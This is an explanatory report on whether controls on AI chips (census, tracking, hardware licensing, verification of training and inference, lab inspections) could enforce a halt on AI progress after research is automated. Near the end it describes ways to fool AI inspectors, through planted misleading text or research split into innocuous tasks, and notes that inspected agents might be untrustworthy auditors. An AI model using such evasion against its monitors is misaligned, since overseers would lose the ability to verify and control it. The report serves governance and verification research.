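# Could controls on AI chips enforce a halt once AI research is automated?

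## What a halt would have to stop, and why chips are the proposed lever

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes mainly from AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors built for AI work in data centres and installed by the thousand. In compute governance, a government uses these chips to control AI by tracking where they are, limiting who may own them, or setting rules for what they may run. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Some researchers want to go much further and use the chips to enforce a halt, a binding stop to advances in the capability of frontier (the most advanced) AI models. Existing models would stay in use.

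Whether chip controls could enforce a halt depends heavily on when someone tries them. While people do most AI research, controls that act slowly and miss some violations might still delay progress by a useful amount. Once AI systems do most of the research, progress could be much faster, and a violation that takes months to notice could be over before anyone responds.

Many people in the industry take the second situation seriously. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".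 The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. An August assessment by the think tank IFP put the number of signers above 1,300.

The signers wanted the option of a pause, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They agreed on little else. One signer from Google, in a comment published in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan is better than panicking. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, accused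 the signers of "softpedaling" the danger, in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on the blog thezvi.

Pacing AI development is weaker than halting it, and the most prominent backer of pacing, Dario Amodei, opposes a halt. In September he called for slower capability gains but ruled out a stop to model training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI, and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). As a first step, Anthropic waits 14 days before applying a new frontier model to research on future models; Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026, *AI*). Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes,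 for the sake of argument, that there are six more model generations between the start and end of runaway progress, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

A 14-day wait and an outright ban pose a similar enforcement problem, because both require an outsider to know whether a company is using a model for AI research. Amodei's answer for Anthropic is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Rival states are unlikely to give each other such access, which is why chip controls are proposed as a way to enforce a halt.

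### Training, inference and research by machine

Training creates or improves a model by feeding it data and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. One answer takes very little compute, but a company can run a great many copies of the model at once.

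An AI system that does research uses inference to propose experiments, write the code, start the runs and read the results. Many of the experiments are training runs, often small ones. A rule aimed only at giant training runs would therefore miss much of automated research.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Nobody knows how fast progress would become. IFP says that capabilities could jump every week or day in the most worrying scenarios, but that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend if data or some other input runs short.

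Evidence that IFP gathered in August 2026 shows that AI research is being automated quickly, though the evidence is clearer for some parts of research than for others. The length of software engineering tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling roughly every seven months. Researchers at Anthropic found that the company's models now clearly outperform people on a fixed time budget at speeding up model training, which is one part of AI research. There is less evidence about research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. But in one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. In a simple forecast by the research organisation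 METR, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

The automation of AI research seems to be real and growing, but none of these results measures how much it speeds up capability growth, and the evidence on that conflicts. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its recent Mythos models put capability growth on a new, higher trendline. IFP notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August.

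### The case for chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. The fullest argument for focusing on chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. A chip is a physical object in one place, while data, algorithms and trained models are information that people can copy and share without giving anything up.

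Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from this or accompany it:

- Compute is detectable. Large-scale AI work often needs thousands of chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable, since a supplier can withhold a chip from a buyer far more easily than anyone can withhold an algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips can work out the most computing they could have done in a month.
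- Its supply chain is concentrated. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

A government could use these properties for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who can build what, through compulsory reports on large training runs or an international chip registry. Allocation means steering compute towards some developers or purposes and away from others, and it includes changing the overall pace of AI progress. Enforcement means using the hardware itself to make developers comply with rules, for example by physically limiting the links between chips so that nobody can join them into a large cluster, or by requiring several parties to consent to a risky training run.

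The argument is strong but incomplete, because all four properties describe the hardware rather than the work it does. A count of chips gives an upper limit on the amount of computing, but the same chips can serve a chatbot in the morning and train a new model at night. Detectability also depends on scale, since a few dozen chips in an office are much easier to hide than a warehouse that draws as much power as a town.

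Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. Specialised models, including military ones, may be dangerous even though they need little compute. Better algorithms and hardware weaken controls over time, and strict controls give their targets a reason to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build a separate supply chain. Controls could also threaten privacy and trade secrets, and give too much power to whoever runs them. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reserving compute controls for risks that need to be prevented in advance, and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology. They did not agree among themselves on which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Their case that chips are the best available means of controlling AI does not establish that chip controls could sustain a halt.

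### A halt on paper

MIRI, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI capabilities from advancing for as long as safety research needs, potentially decades. They want nearly every country to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two powers without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

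The draft sets its training limits in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low by 2025 standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they consider a limit set too high much worse than one set too low.

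To make the limits checkable, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, through mandatory reporting among other means, and track new ones from the factory. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of chip capacity equal to one H100; sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.) An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it achieves half of that in practice, sixteen of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but breaking the prohibition would take several years or many more chips.

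Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to a chip that report or limit its use. These would let owners do more with their chips under fewer inspections. People could keep using today's AI applications. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would bring lost benefits, costs to industry and markets, leaks of sensitive information, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, and the end of the American lead.

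Under the draft, the coalition would also restrict research that advances frontier AI or endangers verification, since better algorithms could raise capability even under a fixed FLOP limit. This restriction has little to do with chips, and the coalition would police it through interviews and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues aim to stop progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, whereas this report asks about a halt after that point. In November 2025, they judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. By the following August, according to IFP, Anthropic's models had outperformed human researchers on some AI research tasks. Monitoring under the draft starts by separating inference on existing models from the training of new ones. That distinction offers less protection as existing models get better at AI research, because a halt would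 then also have to stop inference, or at least distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones.

Three of the same researchers had already allowed for this in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). The paper distinguishes three capacities that authorities may need: restricting training, restricting inference (which covers automated AI research) and restricting post-training, the further training that refines a finished base model. If dangerous systems already exist, limits on inference matter more and limits on new training matter less. The paper sorts the tools for imposing these restrictions into six groups and grades each tool's readiness as high (no technological hurdles), medium (significant work ahead) or low (no working prototype).

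| Group | Examples graded high | Examples graded lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Location tracking through chip hardware (low) |
| Chip manufacturing | Spotting new chip plants; verifiably shutting plants down | Checking that new chips carry the required mechanisms (low) |
| Compute monitoring | Setting compute thresholds; controls at the data centre | Hardware-enabled mechanisms; monitoring by software (both low) |
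| Other monitoring | Outside evaluations; whistleblowers; espionage | Automated auditors (low) |
| Limiting proliferation | Restricting open release of models | Securing model weights (medium); models tied to specific hardware (low) |
| Research | Tracking key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous algorithmic research (medium) |

The tools that would work from inside the chip are not ready, and those that are ready mostly rely on inspectors, paperwork and spies. Some of the high readiness grades look generous. Data-centre controls, for example, include both kill switches and attempts to classify a workload from outside measurements, but cutting the power is much easier than telling what a chip is computing. Barnett and colleagues conclude that most plans for a halt depend on at least some tools with low readiness. They also describe a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders act only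 after AI is very advanced and has done substantial harm. Governments would then have to respond to the emergency before building the monitoring, and might have to restrict inference as well as training from the outset.

Leaving aside the research bans, a halt that relies on chips needs a system that does three things. First, it must find the chips, including those used in a covert project, which is AI development hidden on undeclared chips. Second, it must check what the known chips are doing. Verification is the set of methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules. The party that must show compliance is the Prover, and the party that checks it is the Verifier. Third, the system must leave the other parties enough time to respond to a breakout, in which a party resumes forbidden development, secretly or openly. They have only a limited response window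 before the breakout becomes decisive, and faster research shortens that window.

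## Finding the chips and being able to switch them off

A coalition enforcing a halt would begin by counting AI chips, at first mostly from company records. Nearly every advanced AI chip comes from a handful of plants. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. These companies' production records would show roughly how many chips exist, and the United States and its allies could demand them at once. Getting records from Huawei and SMIC, which design and make AI chips in China, would require Chinese cooperation.

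### From factory records to addresses

Sales records would show who bought the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, though. The sites in Epoch's catalogue of large data centres house only 15% of the chips. Governments could locate many more because, unlike Epoch, they can compel companies to hand over delivery records.

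Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and match serial numbers against the sales records. Each state would have to let them in. If the count fell short, inspectors would know that chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

To find undeclared sites, the coalition would look for buildings that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Satellites need nobody's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to the airspace, and power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities. All of these methods get weaker as sites get smaller, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures indicate:

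| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide of at least this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

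Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

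Spies, leaks and whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates the use of human sources as highly feasible within a year. However, a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

Tracking new chips looks easier. Auditors at the plants would record each chip as it came off the production line and follow it through testing, packaging and installation at a monitored site. The coalition would shut any plant it could not audit. China would have to admit auditors to its own plants, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that plants for frontier chips are currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret. If the tracking works, the hidden stock cannot grow once the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for existing chips to fail before the other controls do.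 Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### What the census would miss

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a deal in which the United States and China move nearly all their chips into licensed data centres open to inspection by the other side's auditors. The group expects the two governments to trace about 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the plan, they would start with the giant data centres, which hold most of the chips and use too much power to hide. Customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead them to the rest.

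The plan's covert-project supplement gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5% of world compute. The figure is forecasters' judgement, since nobody has tried to take a census of AI chips.

The number of chips in 0.5% depends on the size of the world stock. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents, which it put at around 5% of the total. That implies a stock of about 20 million, so 0.5% would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The stock has grown since, and the hidden amount would grow with it. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when 0.5% would be 1 million. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000. A coalition that starts its census late would have to find a larger share of the chips to keep the hidden amount the same.

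A covert stock of 100,000 chips would be hard to notice in China because it would be less than 4% of the country's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two independent estimates, one from the supply of chips and one from the needs of Chinese models, agree on this figure, though both have large uncertainties. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% figure to China's own chips, which would leave only about 42,000 unaccounted for. The tracing and covert-project estimates evidently measure slightly different things, and it is safer to plan around the larger number.

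Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. If the chips were well linked and ran at half their peak speed, they would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under six hours. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same chips would take nearly eight months to reach. The number of missing chips a coalition can tolerate therefore depends heavily on the limit it wants to enforce.

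Past smuggling suggests that the 0.5% estimate for a covert project is optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world stock, six times the covert-project estimate. This does not refute Plan A, because the smuggling happened without auditors in the chip plants or inspectors at the destination. But these chips can no longer be traced through paperwork, and a Chinese covert project could start with them.

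### Why MIRI added a memory limit

Even with a perfect census of chips, regulators would need a rule for which ones to monitor. MIRI's draft would make owners register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. MIRI chose a bandwidth that almost no home internet connection reaches, so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

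The draft prohibited developers from spreading a training run across many small unregistered clusters, since the clusters would be working together. This rule could have been hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one small cluster might have been unable to show that it was part of a larger group.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit as a remedy, requiring owners to also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. Training a large model takes a lot of memory as well as computing power, so this limit reduces what each unregistered cluster can contribute. MIRI's simulations suggest that it nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of clusters needed by five. The operation would then need tens of thousands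 of clusters, and any of the technicians visiting them might report it.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to untested scales, so the exact multiples are somewhat uncertain. The conclusion also depends on the census having already found most of the chips. A related paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting as well as the two limits.

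The new limit does less to restrict automated research. Copies of a finished model can work separately, so running them does not require tens of thousands of clusters to exchange data. At one byte each, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB, which fits on a cluster below the registration threshold. MIRI's amendment makes it harder to train a new frontier model in secret, but enforcing a halt would also mean dealing with unregistered chips that run an existing one.

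### Controls inside the chip

If chips could enforce rules themselves, the coalition would depend less on finding every one. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined two such hardware-enabled mechanisms in a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, looking for features that might let the US government exempt a chip from export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a similar case that month in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), arguing that export controls must be very broad to work alone, which hurts American firms and may drive buyers to other suppliers. In December, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new restrictions.

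The first RAND mechanism is offline licensing. The owner sends the regulator a chip's identity and whatever evidence of good conduct the regulator requires. The regulator returns a digitally signed licence for a fixed period or amount of computing. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence expires. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can carry the licence in on a drive.

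The regulator stops the chips by declining to renew their licences. The disadvantage is the delay, because a chip with a 30-day licence could run for up to a month after the decision. A major advantage is that this also works on chips nobody can find, since they stop when their licences run out.

Chips that have already been sold are the hard case. James Petrie's 2024 paper proposes adding offline licensing to them through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features this would need. But a state that is hiding chips will not install the update. A state with the chips and good laboratories could also attack the hardware directly, though doing that reliably to thousands of chips would be much harder than doing it to one.

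RAND's other mechanism limits which chips can exchange data at full speed. The regulator or manufacturer assigns each chip to a fixed set, and chips check each other's identity when they connect. Links to anything outside the set are slow. Each set is big enough for ordinary business but too small to train a frontier model. A state that owns the chips might tamper with the identity checks or find ways to train over slow links, which progress in distributed training makes easier. The mechanism would probably have to go into new chips, because it requires control over their connections. Like MIRI's memory rule, and for the same reason, it does little to limit inference.

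Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a two-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without the key. A state might extract keys from some chips. It might also stop answering, but that would be grounds for an inspection. Existing chips could take part after a software update if they already hold a suitable key.

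*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location checks as a way for owners to prove they have not diverted their chips to restricted buyers. That suits export controls, where the issue is often which country a chip is in. A halt needs more precision, because the Verifier would have to know that a chip in China was at its declared site. That would take a trusted server at or very near the site.

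With remote disablement, the regulator shuts down a chip by sending it a signed command. This could be faster than letting a licence expire, but a state can block the command by keeping its chips off the network. Manufacturers might add the feature to some existing chips through firmware, if the owners agreed. Owners would have good reason to refuse, because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could shut down a country's data centres. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other disable its chips unilaterally, so a treaty would presumably require both governments to approve a command.

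Inspectors at a monitored site can also cut the power, a cruder option that works on any chip. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because every chip would be in a monitored facility and an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point.

All of the chip-based mechanisms need more engineering work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 of them by function and finds that engineers have largely not examined the ones that policy proposals invoke. Against a state, chips that show signs of tampering may be more realistic than chips that nobody can tamper with. The coalition would still need inspectors with access to the chips to check for those signs.

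### What the law requires in December 2026

Existing American law governs who may buy or rent chips. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department formalised a decision to allow licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines this loosening. The administration still bars the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, from China, according to 2026 testimony from the Hudson Institute, which also complains that enforcement has drifted.

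Remote access was a large gap in these rules, because Chinese companies could use chips in foreign data centres without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows the gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the rule that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule could give regulators better information about who uses chips abroad, but it doesn't cover American companies' own research or chips that China already has.

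The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to carry security mechanisms, including location checks, before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions software authentication and periodic check-ins with a server as possible mechanisms. The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a version, and in July 2026 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to put the act into the annual defence bill. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for that bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun, and the act does not appear to have become law.

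Opponents of the Chip Security Act, such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argue that compulsory location checks would create new security weaknesses in American chips and the systems that run on them. Supporters reply that the bill does not allow the most intrusive requirements. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the bill as ruling out any requirement for features that might hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The act would therefore help inspectors find exported chips, but it would not require offline licensing or any other way to stop them from running.

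## Checking what known chips are used for

Once inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still need to know what the chips are computing. The owner will not want to show them its code, data or model weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs without revealing any of these, and later proposals borrow heavily from it. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

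### Catching a forbidden training run

Shavit's scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner keeps this snapshot. The firmware records a hash, a short code that identifies the snapshot without revealing its contents. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
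2. The Prover keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. The Verifier picks chips at random. Inspectors check each one for tampering and read its hashes.
4. For each hash, the Prover produces the transcript of the run that led to the snapshot. On a sealed cluster that both sides trust, the Verifier reruns a few short stretches of training from one checkpoint to the next and tests whether the results roughly match. If the transcript is genuine, the Verifier can check it against the rules, for example by adding up the FLOP.

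The scheme relies on how hard it is to invent a false training history that ends in exactly the same weights. It also relies on inspecting enough chips. In each monitoring period, the Verifier must inspect at least *s* chips:

s ≥ [log(1−p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1−e^(−f·T_m)))] · T_m/T

- *p* is the desired probability of catching the run.
- *H* is the size of run, in FLOP, that the Verifier wants to catch.
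- *a* is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- *f* is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.
- *T_m* is the length of the monitoring period in days, and so the longest delay between the end of the run and its detection.

The term H/(aTC) is the share of the Prover's chips that the run needs, and 1−e^(−f·T_m) is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot during the period. Their product is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The guarantee covers runs that reach 2H, because a snapshot taken before the run passes H does not show a violation.

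In one of Shavit's cases, the Prover owns 100,000 H100s and the run takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the projected requirement for a larger version of Chinchilla. Spread over a year, it needs about 314 chips, or 0.3% of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of them will have at least one after 30 days. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, the Verifier must inspect about 63 chips a month, or roughly 770 a year. Stricter requirements raise the number quickly:

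| Requirement | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| Original case | 770 |
| Detection within 7 days | 1,460 |
| Detection within 1 day | 7,700 |
| A run one-tenth the size, detected within 30 days | 7,700 |
| A run one-tenth the size, detected within 1 day | 77,000 |

Faster detection takes more inspections because only about half the chips have taken a snapshot after a week, and a tenth after a day. Taking three snapshots a day would bring the number of inspections needed for one-day detection back down to 770, but pausing a chip for each snapshot can hold up every other chip in the run. The smaller run, at about 10²⁴ FLOP, is roughly the size that MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit.

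Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This assumes 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, and inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. It also assumes the goal is a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. Those chips amount to 30 million H100-equivalents, more than the 20 million or so that existed in April 2026. Even MIRI's lower limit would require only about 2,300 inspectors, so staffing is probably not the main obstacle.

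### What was missing in 2023

The biggest gap was the fourth step, because nobody had a reliable test for false transcripts and researchers had already fooled the existing tests. Shavit suggested making the Prover commit to its data and settings before a run begins, when it cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is harder in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and so generates much of the data during the run. Firmware also had no straightforward way to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have had to be exempt.

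Rerunning a computation was another problem, because small rounding differences build up and the second result drifts from the first. This now looks solvable, at least for inference. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya reports reproducing a small model's output exactly. The operator has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The program that reproduces the output is a slow proof of concept.

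Researchers have also made progress in telling training from inference. Chips exchange far more data with each other during training than during inference, and the two produce different patterns of power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current in an Nvidia H200, including cases where training was hidden inside declared inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also looks for ways to identify work from physical signals. Cankaya describes an AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to classify work as training or inference.

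False transcripts remain a problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for faked code and data among the main open challenges.

### When the researchers are models

Shavit's scheme targets large training runs, but automated researchers are already trained models running inference. Shavit suggested in a footnote that snapshots could also verify inference. The snapshots would show which model a chip was running, but not whether the model was helping a hospital or designing its own successor. To stop automated research, a Verifier has to know what the inference is for, or prohibit capable models from running at all.

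Baker and colleagues cover inference as well as training. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others:

| Layer | How it could check inference | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of which model produced which output | Limited versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables sample the traffic and compare it with declared work | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
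| Physical sensors | Power readings show how much computing took place, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Sensors could fit existing chips; the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report forbidden uses | Could start quickly; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Could start quickly; effectiveness unclear |
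| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Already exists; effectiveness unclear |

The layers that rely on people are the most ready, but automation weakens them. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a violation. A covert project with automated researchers might need only a few leaders and some technicians. The technical layers do not have this weakness, but Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Smaller amounts of inference could fall within the sensors' margin of error, though chip features and network taps might still detect them.

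Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They expect new features inside chips to take several years to design and spread, while devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work.

Cankaya's proposal takes the second route, and it deals with inference most directly. It assumes that the United States and China distrust each other's chips completely, and that guards and inspectors control physical access to the data centre. A user's request would pass through the system as follows:

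1. The request enters a group of servers through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap copies the traffic and sends only hashes of it to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the original.
2. The Prover records what each stretch of traffic was, for instance an answer to a particular request.
3. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover feeds the matching traffic into a sealed audit room inside the data centre.
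4. The room holds at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each reruns the model, confirms that it gives the recorded answer, and checks that the model is on an approved list and that the answer shows no sign of a forbidden use.
5. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

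Neither side has to trust the other's computers, and the Verifier never sees the user's request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for the tap in which each side's processors check the same hashes. It does not specify which work should be allowed.

If the Verifier makes 3,000 random checks and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre. But 0.1% of the output of 20 million H100-equivalents is the output of 20,000, which could support a lot of research.

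Many of the parts exist, such as the network taps that stock exchanges already use, but nobody has built a complete system and tested it against attacks. Cankaya wants one that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than a tenth as much as the chips it monitors. Engineers have yet to make a tamper-resistant device that strips hidden messages from the traffic, or cheap shielding that stops servers from leaking data by radio or through power lines. Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the audit room, but they are slow. In one test, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took more than 13 minutes.

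Judging what a piece of work is for may be the hardest part. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the most difficult violation to catch, and automated research on a permitted model is a case of this. The audit room could use AI inspectors to read the work, but a Prover might plant text that misleads them or split a research project into tasks that look like ordinary programming. The system will probably be able to establish which model ran and what it produced well before it can reliably recognise AI research.

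### Letting inspectors into the lab

All this engineering is meant to protect secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, which would do without most of it. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff and walk through the data centres.

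Checking what chips are used for suits automated research better than limiting training. Inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they advance AI capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, track how much compute a company uses for its own inference, and stop agents from launching training runs. Most companies already keep the necessary logs, so inspectors would need permission more than new technology. Choussat and Khoja think this could sustain a slowdown for many years while better tools are developed.

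The logs would be far too long for people to read, so AI systems would have to search them. Choussat and Khoja suggest using either the company's own agents or trusted outside ones. Outside agents seem much safer, since the company's agents might be the systems under inspection.

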